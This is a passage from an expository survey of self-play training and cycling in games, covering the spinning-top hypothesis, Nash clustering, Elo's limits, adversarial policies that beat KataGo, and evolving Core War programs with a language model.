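In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, naive self-play became steadily harder to exploit during training, and its agent also beat the regularised ones directly. Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps only where naive self-play cycles. That fits the *xy* game, where the pull helps by stopping the rotation. But Animal Shogi is the only one of the four games in which naive self-play clearly converged. In the others, Savcı inferred cycling mainly because exploitability barely fell, which slow learning could also explain.

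The fixed reference did badly here partly because Savcı kept the pull constant, whereas Ataraxos weakened it. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, found that even a weakening pull towards random play has a drawback, because it encourages every action equally, including useless ones. They added a "forfeit" move, which scores worse than any ordinary loss, to a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. Their own method pulls towards an average of the agent's recent network weights. It performed about as well as a weakening pull towards random play in the original game, and better once the forfeit move was added.

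The gap widened when players had to walk across a grid to choose rock, paper or scissors, and forfeited if they didn't arrive in time. A strong pull towards random play made agents wander and forfeit, but once the pull was weak enough for them to arrive reliably, it was too weak to keep their choices mixed. EMAgnet's reference stopped pulling the agent towards forfeits as the agent learned to avoid them. The agent's strategy still moved in small cycles near the equilibrium, and the averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one, so the method still partly relied on averaging.

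### From small games to large ones

Low exploitability in a small game doesn't guarantee it in a large one. Rudolph and colleagues note that small benchmarks such as Leduc poker reward very precise probabilities in a few situations that come up repeatedly. In a large game, the agent has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen. Regularisation can stop the agent from cycling, but it can't by itself teach the agent to handle unfamiliar situations. In Savcı's 11-by-11 Hex experiment, new opponents beat every kind of agent about nine times in ten.

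With enough training, simple methods can nevertheless become very strong in large games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time strategy game where players command armies on a partly hidden grid. The agent trained only against its current self. Apart from a bonus for varied choices, its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Unlike AlphaStar, it used no league or human games, although Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent topped the public rankings for ten weeks in a row. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, 189–67 and 32–18.

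In the longer of those series, a top player played 256 games against an agent that never changed, and would probably have found any simple trick that won every time. But these are win rates against people, who can try far fewer strategies than a training run can. The Othello results suggest that this difference may matter, because the new opponent won 55% of its games against even the most robust agent after only 400 training updates, compared with the agent's 1,000.

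## The spinning-top shape of real games

How much protection a learner needs against cycling depends on the game as well as the training method. Self-play against only the newest agent works in a purely transitive game and fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy fall between these extremes, with cycles most numerous among strategies of middling skill and rare among the best and the worst.

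A real game's strategies can be arranged vertically by transitive strength, the part of skill that a single ranking can express. If the width at each level represents the number of cycles there, the resulting shape looks like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

The hypothesis assumes that an enjoyable game must reward practice, so that experienced players usually beat beginners, and leave room for different styles. At low levels, a style can win just because opponents haven't learned to counter it. Strong players know the counters, so results between them depend more on skill, and the shape narrows toward the top. It also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

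If this is right, an agent that starts strong will meet fewer cycles and can use a simpler training method. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest this is why AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, managed with self-play and search, while AlphaStar used a league. But they infer how many cycles each project faced from the method it used, so these examples don't test the explanation.

### Cycles built from signals

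The hypothesis predicts very long cycles somewhere in the middle of the stack, and Czarnecki and colleagues proved that most long games contain them. They call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can pass *n* bits of information to the other through its moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible. In such a game, any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down) describes some real set of strategies. The proof constructs them:

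1. Number the strategies, and give each one a copy of the table.
2. Have each player use its early moves to spell out its own number in binary.
3. Once both players know both numbers, have them look up the result.
4. Have them play to produce that result, with the designated loser cooperating in its own defeat.

Numbered strategies form a cycle if each beats all those with lower numbers, except that the last loses to the first. The first then beats the last, the last beats the one before it, and so on back down to the first.

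Rock-paper-scissors players can exchange zero bits of information before the result is settled, because the first move settles it. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) allows 5.58 bits, enough for the game to contain any payoff table of 47 strategies. In Go, each player can fill its own half of the board, 180 points, in any of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ orders. The centre point is still empty at the end, so Black can either resign or play there and win. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, players could exchange 36,000 bits through tiny movements, at 60 bits a second.

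These strategies are contrived, because nobody trying to win at Go fills half the board in a coded order and then resigns on cue. The proof shows how much cycling is possible in a game, but not how many cycles a learner will encounter.

It also applies too widely to explain what makes a game enjoyable. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that almost any game with many moves has long cycles, probably even one with random outcomes. The reviewer suspected that the problem depends on deterministic play. An agent that trains against a deterministic opponent only has to learn the one line of play that beats it. If the opponent played every possible move some of the time, a best response would have to be good everywhere, at least in games without hidden information. Czarnecki and colleagues left strategies that mix their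 moves to future research.

The proof doesn't show where in the stack the cycles lie, either. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle because the strategies that form them aim neither to win nor to lose. They support this with a calculation for noughts and crosses, with players required to search a fixed number of moves ahead. As the search got deeper, players had less freedom to send signals, and the guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly. But the guarantee is only a lower bound, so longer cycles could remain among players that search deeply.

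### Sorting strategies into clusters

The simplest version of the spinning top is a layered game. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so every cycle stays within a single layer. From the top down, the layers get larger until the widest one, then get smaller.

Real games are rarely this tidy, so Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering. The method finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and groups the strategies played in it into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies, forms the next cluster from an equilibrium of the remaining game, and repeats until no strategies are left. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across strategies.

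Take five strategies, where A beats all the others, B, C and D form a cycle, and E loses to all the others:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **C** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **D** | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **E** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first equilibrium is A alone. Without A, the equilibrium is to play B, C and D one third of the time each. Removing those three leaves only E. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which form a small spinning-top shape.

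An earlier cluster always at least ties with a later one when both play their best mixtures, but an individual strategy in the later cluster can still beat one in the earlier cluster. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beats rock and loses to paper and scissors. It would lose on average to an even mixture of the other three, so it would belong to the second cluster, even though it always beats rock, which is in the first.

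Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that if a training population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must come from a stronger cluster. Such a strategy would also beat any mixture of the cluster's members, including their equilibrium mixture. But that mixture at least ties with every strategy that remained when the cluster formed, so the new strategy must belong to an earlier cluster.

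In the example, a learner with a population of B, C and D can only move to A next. A learner that stores just one opponent, starts with B and always picks the weakest strategy that beats its current one moves to D, then C, then back to B, and never reaches A. Covering the whole cluster guarantees progress but isn't always necessary. Here, two opponents are enough because no member of the cycle beats both of the others.

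### Sampled agents and the critical population size

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games. Eight were small board games: noughts and crosses, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, 3-by-3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used the results from AlphaStar's league.

Even noughts and crosses has around 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so the researchers had to work with samples. For each board game, they set up 2,000 search programs that differed in how far they searched and in the random seed that chose their moves when the search gave no answer. Removing programs with identical results left about 1,000 per game. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength.

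They then simulated learning on these samples. The learner started with a population of the weakest agents and, at each step, replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, and larger ones became stronger before they got stuck in a cycle. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the population reached the best agents in almost every experiment.

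Games that people don't usually play for fun behaved differently. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill increased. A good Blotto player has to divide its units among the areas unpredictably, so stronger play requires mixing more strategies. In the disc game, whose agents are points in a plane that beat one another in cycles, no population size prevented cycling. In a purely transitive game, a population of one was enough to prevent it.

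The critical size helps explain why a league can succeed where naive self-play fails, but it is hard to apply. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the widest layer's size without exploring the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. The simulated learner also picked from a finished table of results, while a real one has to train each new agent. One reviewer objected that the paper offers no concrete advice for training agents. The NeurIPS meta-review called the paper borderline, accepted because its perspective might lead to new ideas.

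### Human chess and Xiangqi

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) repeated the analysis with human games, since search programs may not play like people. They collected over a billion records from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 games per month from Lichess. They grouped players by Elo rating and treated each group as one strategy. The payoff between two groups was the average result of their games, with each group playing both white and black.

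Both the clusters and the number of three-player cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both sites. Counting only three-player cycles is reasonable because, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes, if every pair has a winner, a set of players without a cycle of three has no cycles at all. In a simulation like Czarnecki and colleagues', populations of 50 or more rating groups reached the top.

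Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that these cycles help explain why many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since players there have to learn to handle many different styles. But most players are also in this range, which could explain both the cycles and the number of players who get stuck, without one causing the other.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, used the same method on more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the largest clusters at middling ratings. They also report a cycle among three versions of a program trained by AlphaZero-style self-play. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%, although the paper misprints the pair of players for the last figure. Each pair played at least 100 games. If the second and third versions played only 100, the second would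 win at least 54% of them about one time in four even if the two were equally strong, so the cycle might not be real.

Li and colleagues then built JiangJun, a Xiangqi program based on PSRO. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a practical test. An opponent approximating a best response won 8.4% of its games against JiangJun and 25.5% against the ordinary self-play program. JiangJun also won 85% of its games against the self-play program, so part of the difference may come from general skill instead of better protection against cycles.

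### How much of the shape comes from the sample

Czarnecki and colleagues chose their agents in a way that would produce part of the spinning-top shape in almost any game. Of the 2,000 programs for each board game, 900 tried to lose, which ensured that the shape had a lower half. Most of the variety came from the random seed, which mattered only when a program's search stopped before the end of the game. In a small game, the deepest searches can reach the end, so the programs that use them tend to play alike, and removing duplicates leaves few of them at the top.

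AlphaStar's agents never tried to lose, yet their results also narrowed at the bottom. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this to the order of training. Later agents trained to beat the earliest ones, which never had a chance to learn a defence. They say this shape describes AlphaStar's league and may not describe StarCraft itself.

Arithmetic also limits how many cycles very strong and very weak strategies can belong to. A strategy that beats *w* others and loses to *l* can belong to at most *w* × *l* cycles of three, because each cycle includes one opponent it beats and one it loses to. With 100 opponents, a strategy that wins half its pairings could belong to up to 2,500 cycles, one that wins 95 could belong to at most 475, and one that wins all 100 could belong to none. A plot of cycles against win rate will therefore tend to narrow at both ends whatever the game. Cluster sizes don't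 have this particular limit, so they are better evidence of the spinning-top shape.

The same NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a random table of results would also produce the shape. Czarnecki and colleagues' appendix suggests that it can, if the table has some transitive structure. They gave each agent a strength drawn from a bell curve, took the difference for each pairing and added random noise. The clusters were again largest in the middle. They attribute this to most agents having close to average strength, which is where noise most easily creates cycles. When they instead drew ratings evenly from 0 to 2,000 and added noise to the win probabilities, the clusters grew towards the top. The two kinds of game also differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests the bulge partly reflects where the sampled agents are concentrated.

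In one experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues avoided sampling by listing all 161 strategies in a small game about guessing the value of a visible bit. They still found the spinning-top shape, with clusters of up to 40 strategies. However, they designed the game to have this shape, so the experiment shows only that the shape can exist without biased sampling.

The human data have different problems. When two rating groups had never played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo's formula predicts, and Li and colleagues did the same for Xiangqi. These predictions are always transitive. Groups at the extremes have fewer players and probably more missing results, which would make cycles look rarer there. Grouping players by rating also averages out the differences in individual style that the hypothesis is about.

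Between neighbouring groups, chance can easily reverse the result. For two groups 10 Elo points apart, the formula gives the stronger one a 51.4% chance of winning. Over 100 games without draws, the weaker group would win more games about a third of the time. The Xiangqi data are especially thin. With 50 rating groups, for example, 10,000 games would average only about eight per pairing.

A fairer test would compare the number of cycles with the number expected from luck alone. *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests* (Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues, 2025) did this for tennis and fencing by redrawing every result at random, using win probabilities based on the players' strengths. In men's tennis and men's sabre, the real results contained fewer three-player cycles than the simulated ones. Neither the chess nor the Xiangqi study reports such a comparison.

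Raw counts of cycles can mislead without this baseline. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) found cycles in 12.4% of trios in men's professional tennis and 13.9% in women's. The figure would be 25% if every pairing were a coin toss. Tennis is more orderly than that, but upsets could still account for many of the cycles.

### Transitive games that Elo gets wrong

A poor fit to Elo ratings can also make a game look more cyclic than it is. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) distinguish two properties that Elo combines. A game is transitive if the players can be ranked so that each one beats everyone below. It is additive if it also meets the stricter log-odds condition for an exact Elo fit.

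Suppose player 1 beats each of the other two in 55% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. The game has no cycle, and player 1 is plainly first. But when every pair plays equally often, Elo orders players by their total score. Player 1 scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 and player 2 scores 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, so Elo ranks player 2 first. It predicts that player 1 will win only 39% of games against player 2, instead of 55%.

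Bertrand and colleagues fix this with a second number per player. The log odds of *i* beating *j* become

*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)

where *u* is a player's strength and *v*, always positive here, is its consistency. A highly consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and nearly always loses to stronger ones. These values reproduce the example, apart from rounding:

| | Strength *u* | Consistency *v* |
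|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 2.01 | 0.10 |
| **Player 2** | 1.19 | 2.47 |
| **Player 3** | 0 | 1.00 |

Player 1 is the strongest but very inconsistent, so it beats every opponent only narrowly. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* offers a different remedy, showing that Elo preserves the order of players in a transitive game if the win rates are first suitably transformed. In this example, shrinking large margins nearly to the size of small ones would put player 1 back on top.

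The formula with two numbers is equivalent to a disc game. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game either has a single cycle running through all the players, if their points surround the centre, or is fully transitive, if the centre lies outside the group. A table of log odds is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. They classify a game by the largest of these components.

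They applied this to 4.7 million Lichess games between elite players and 1.7 million professional StarCraft II games. For chess, the largest component was fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games between them. StarCraft also looked mostly transitive, but less so than chess, even when they kept only pairs with more than 200 games.

This weakens the case that an imperfect Elo fit reveals cycles, but it is consistent with the spinning top, which predicts few cycles among elite players. The word "transitive" in the paper's title should be read with care, because smaller cyclic components can remain alongside the largest component. When Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results and predicted them, their method improved on Elo most clearly in games such as Blotto and Kuhn poker, where cycles are common.

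### When similar agents hide the cycles

A game can also look transitive because the players are too similar. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, proved that as a population becomes more uniform, the chance that it contains any cycle usually approaches zero, if small changes in a player produce small, smooth changes in results.

The disc game, with its payoff of *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁, shows how this works. Suppose all the agents are close to the point (1, 0), and write each one as (1 + *a*, *b*), with *a* and *b* small. The payoff to the first agent against the second is then

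(*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁)

The first bracket is a simple ranking by *b*, and the second contains everything cyclic. If *a* and *b* are around 0.1, the ranking part is around 0.1 and the cyclic part around 0.01. If they shrink to 0.01, the cyclic part falls to around 0.0001, a hundredth of the ranking part. The agents then form an almost perfect hierarchy, even though the full disc game consists entirely of cycles. But if the population is gathered around the centre, (0, 0), the ranking part disappears, so cycles survive however similar the agents become.

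This gives a second explanation for the narrow top of the stack. Strong agents from one training run often share an ancestor, a network design and a style, so they may rank in a consistent order among themselves even if an unfamiliar kind of agent could beat them. This may partly explain why AlphaStar's main agents formed so few cycles among themselves. Researchers can't tell from a sample of strong, similar agents whether a game has few cycles at the top or has cycles involving strategies that nobody has sampled.

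Those missing strategies do not have to be strong, either. A strategy from a low cluster can beat one from the top cluster, as with the extra move in rock-paper-scissors. Cebra and Strang give the example of Go, where researchers have trained agents that defeat superhuman programs but lose to human amateurs, even though players traditionally regard the game as highly transitive.

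## Weak programs that beat superhuman Go programs

The research that produced these Go-playing agents began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze agents that had learned through self-play and trained a new opponent against each one, which they called an adversarial policy. An adversarial policy resembles an exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that the frozen agent, or victim, can't adapt to it.

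### Robots that win lying down

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker trained through self-play won 47% of its games. The adversarial blocker fell into a contorted heap and never stood up, yet it won 86%. It had trained for less than 3% as long as the runner, and it could observe only the runner's actions, not its neural network.

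The adversarial blocker won by affecting what the runner saw. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of their games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

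These robots were not especially skilled, so greater skill might have removed their weaknesses. Go programs allowed a much harder test of that idea.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns through self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits per move make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans.

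The adversary started with a random network and learned from games against frozen versions of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

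The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules KataGo was using, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely, and a modest amount of search also defeated it.

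Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This one used 14% of KataGo's training compute and found a much more serious weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

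The adversary used only 600 visits. If the payoff is the probability of winning minus one half, the second row means KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

More search helped KataGo, but it was not a practical solution. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time. The adversary seems to have learned to set traps that are harder for search to detect. With ten million visits, KataGo made its fatal mistake about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves in games where it searched less.

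### The cyclic attack

A Go player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary's attack has three steps:

1. Build a small group and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture unavoidable before KataGo defends the ring.

The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

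Self-play was unlikely to correct this error, because KataGo's opponent was a copy of itself that misjudged the same rings and so would not aim for them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the error.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and coauthor of the paper, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the attack against several more top programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

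Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these wins are remarkable for such a weak player, but a person who understood its strategy could apply it far more widely.

A replica of AlphaZero had weaknesses similar to KataGo's. Wang and colleagues cite work by Finbarr Timbers and others, who trained a similar attacker against the replica. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

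### A cycle that includes beginners

The adversary plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues let the public play against it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games its rank was around 17 kyu, roughly the level of a novice, and a novice among the authors beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The results form a cycle:

- The adversary beats KataGo.
- KataGo beats human professionals, and therefore novices too.
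- Novices beat the adversary.

The adversary was at some disadvantage against humans because its search modeled them as playing like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have made much difference.

The cycle has been presented as a challenge to the spinning-top hypothesis. It refutes a simple version, in which a player that beats every strong opponent must also beat the weak ones, but the full version allows such upsets.

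If the sample contains only the adversary, KataGo and a novice, the method for sorting strategies into clusters puts all three in the top cluster, because they form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If Pelrine is added, he forms the top cluster alone and the cycle drops to the second, because he can beat KataGo with the cyclic attack and the other two with ordinary play. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, but only because the method ranks KataGo below a human whom it would normally beat.

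KataGo was far stronger than any human, yet self-play had left it with a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid. This weakens the suggestion by Czarnecki and colleagues that simpler training methods are enough for agents that start strong.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added more positions as players found new versions of the attack. By May 2023, according to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

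Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more:

- **Added positions.** They attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had each received more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network.
- **Repeated rounds.** They trained KataGo against the original adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
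- **A different architecture.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries:

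| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine repeated rounds | Final round's cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine repeated rounds | "Atari", another cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
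| Nine repeated rounds | "Atari" | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group. The 56% figure, from a few months later, is for a different adversary, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat.

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then forbids the recapture, and a group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives the forbidden moves as input.

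The repeated rounds produced a version of KataGo that beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against, but an adversary called the "atari" attack learned to beat it with less than 5% of the compute used to train that version. In Go, a stone or group is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari.

The transformer was weaker than KataGo, reaching about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. Its defeat is good evidence that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the problem. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) proposes a network that combines both designs. Tseng and colleagues report that it handles a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but is still vulnerable.

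### Fewer weaknesses or different ones

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it might always have another exploit, however many its developers fixed. The defences provide some evidence for each.

The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each percentage point of win rate against a defended KataGo than against the original. The atari adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate against an opponent using 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat KataGo at high search levels. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the repeated rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences.

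But the defences didn't work well against slightly different attacks. The successful adversaries mostly changed the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the group inside it. Humans find all these versions about equally easy to stop. If KataGo had learned the general principle that a ring needs an escape route, these changes should have made little difference.

The results fit one persistent flaw better than many separate ones. The attacks that worked against deep search all used rings, while the gift attack and the one that made KataGo pass too early became less effective as KataGo searched more. However, this pattern may partly come from how Tseng and colleagues looked for attacks, because they started most of their adversaries from ones that already used the cyclic attack. The gift and atari adversaries started from an earlier version that did not. The gift adversary learned a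 new attack and the atari adversary arrived at rings again, but two adversaries are too few to show how many other weaknesses exist.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the shared cause, because playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods such as PSRO and DeepNash that might discover the attacks unaided. No one has yet shown that either approach works on this problem. Their best attack on KataGo's own defence targeted a network from May 2024, so their results don't show how well later versions would resist.

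### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Three years after the first attacks, Samvelyan still cited them as a leading example of a strong agent with a serious weakness. In July 2026, KataGo lost a match to a human in a different way. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Shin began each game with a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated lead of 18.5 points in the deciding game. He had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move.

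Shin planned to avoid fights and secure territory, and he won the last game by 11.5 points. The win was a surprise because KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals at the same handicap. It is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, but it doesn't show whether the cyclic weakness remains.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks the players who had used the cyclic attack. Shin, the best player in the world, needed to receive two stones to win with normal play, whereas Pelrine had used the attack to win while giving away nine. This gap of 11 stones is only a rough measure of the attack's advantage, because the programs and time limits were different.

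### Dota 2 and fighting games

OpenAI Five's public games give some idea of how well public play can reveal such weaknesses. The program controlled all five players on a team in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against it online for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it played 7,257 games and won 99.4% of them. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so 13 were to teams that had already beaten it. Some of those teams may have found a tactic that worked repeatedly, but the totals alone aren't enough to rule out skill or luck.

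These games are weak evidence of how well the best possible opponent would do. People had four days to experiment and no copy of the program to train against. KataGo had been public for years before an automated search exposed its weakness with ring-shaped groups, so a few days of human play could easily miss a similar weakness.

Automated exploiters have been far more successful in fighting games. The 94% win rate against a league-trained Street Fighter agent appears in the 2026 dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, but that chapter is based on *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), so the figure doesn't reflect two further years of progress. In the same project, an agent learned to consistently beat all 12 of the game's built-in characters, but it was difficult to train an agent for two-player matches that a dedicated opponent could not exploit.

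However, the exploiter's 94% win rate could mean either that it found a narrow weakness or that it became the better fighter. Wang and colleagues settled this question for Go by showing that their adversary lost to novices. The same kind of test in Street Fighter would match the exploiter against a range of other opponents, including some that the league-trained agent beats easily.

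## Evolving fighting programs with language models in Core War

Testing whether an exploiter is strong in general requires many different opponents. Core War, a programming game that A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984, provides them. According to Core War UK's *Steal This Article!*, one archive holds more than 4,000 programs published by hobbyists. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used several hundred human-written programs to test those that a language model had evolved through self-play.

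### How Core War works

In Core War, two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. Players write warriors in Redcode, a simple assembly-like language. A simulated computer executes one instruction from each warrior in turn, and the last warrior still running wins.

The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. Warriors usually attack by writing DAT instructions, which end any process that tries to execute them. The SPL instruction starts an extra process. A warrior with many processes is hard to kill because the opponent has to stop all of them, but each process runs less often.

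Corewar Docs' *Strategies* describes three classic approaches that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle:

| Strategy | Method | Tends to beat | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber (rock) | Copies DAT instructions across the memory | Scanners | The bombs act as decoys, and scanners are long programs that are easy to hit |
| Replicator (paper) | Makes many copies of itself, each with its own processes | Bombers | When some copies die, the others keep running, and run faster |
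| Scanner (scissors) | Searches for enemy code and attacks it | Replicators | It plants SPL instructions that start useless processes and slow down the working copies |

These are only tendencies, and many warriors combine several strategies.

### The Digital Red Queen loop

Digital Red Queen (DRQ) starts with one warrior and adds another in each round. Each new warrior evolves to do well against the earlier champions, which never change. Sakana AI, the company behind the study, describes the loop in its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, as a minimal version of existing self-play methods. DRQ resembles a hall of fame, except that the new warrior fights all its opponents at once in the same memory.

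In a battle with *N* warriors and *T* time steps, *N* points are available, spread evenly over the steps. The warriors still alive at each step split that step's points equally. Warrior *i* therefore scores

Σₜ (*N*/*T*) × *A*ᵢ(*t*) / Σⱼ *A*ⱼ(*t*)

where *A* is 1 for a living warrior and 0 for a dead one. Suppose a warrior kills its only opponent after 20,000 of 80,000 steps. It earns 0.25 points up to then and 1.5 afterwards, for a total of 1.75, while the opponent gets 0.25. If both survive to the end, they get 1 point each. In a larger battle, a warrior gains from every death, whoever caused it, so it can pay to stay out of the way while the others fight.

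Within each round, a search method called MAP-Elites keeps a varied collection of warriors. It sorts them into a grid according to how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use, and keeps only the best warrior in each cell. The search repeats four steps:

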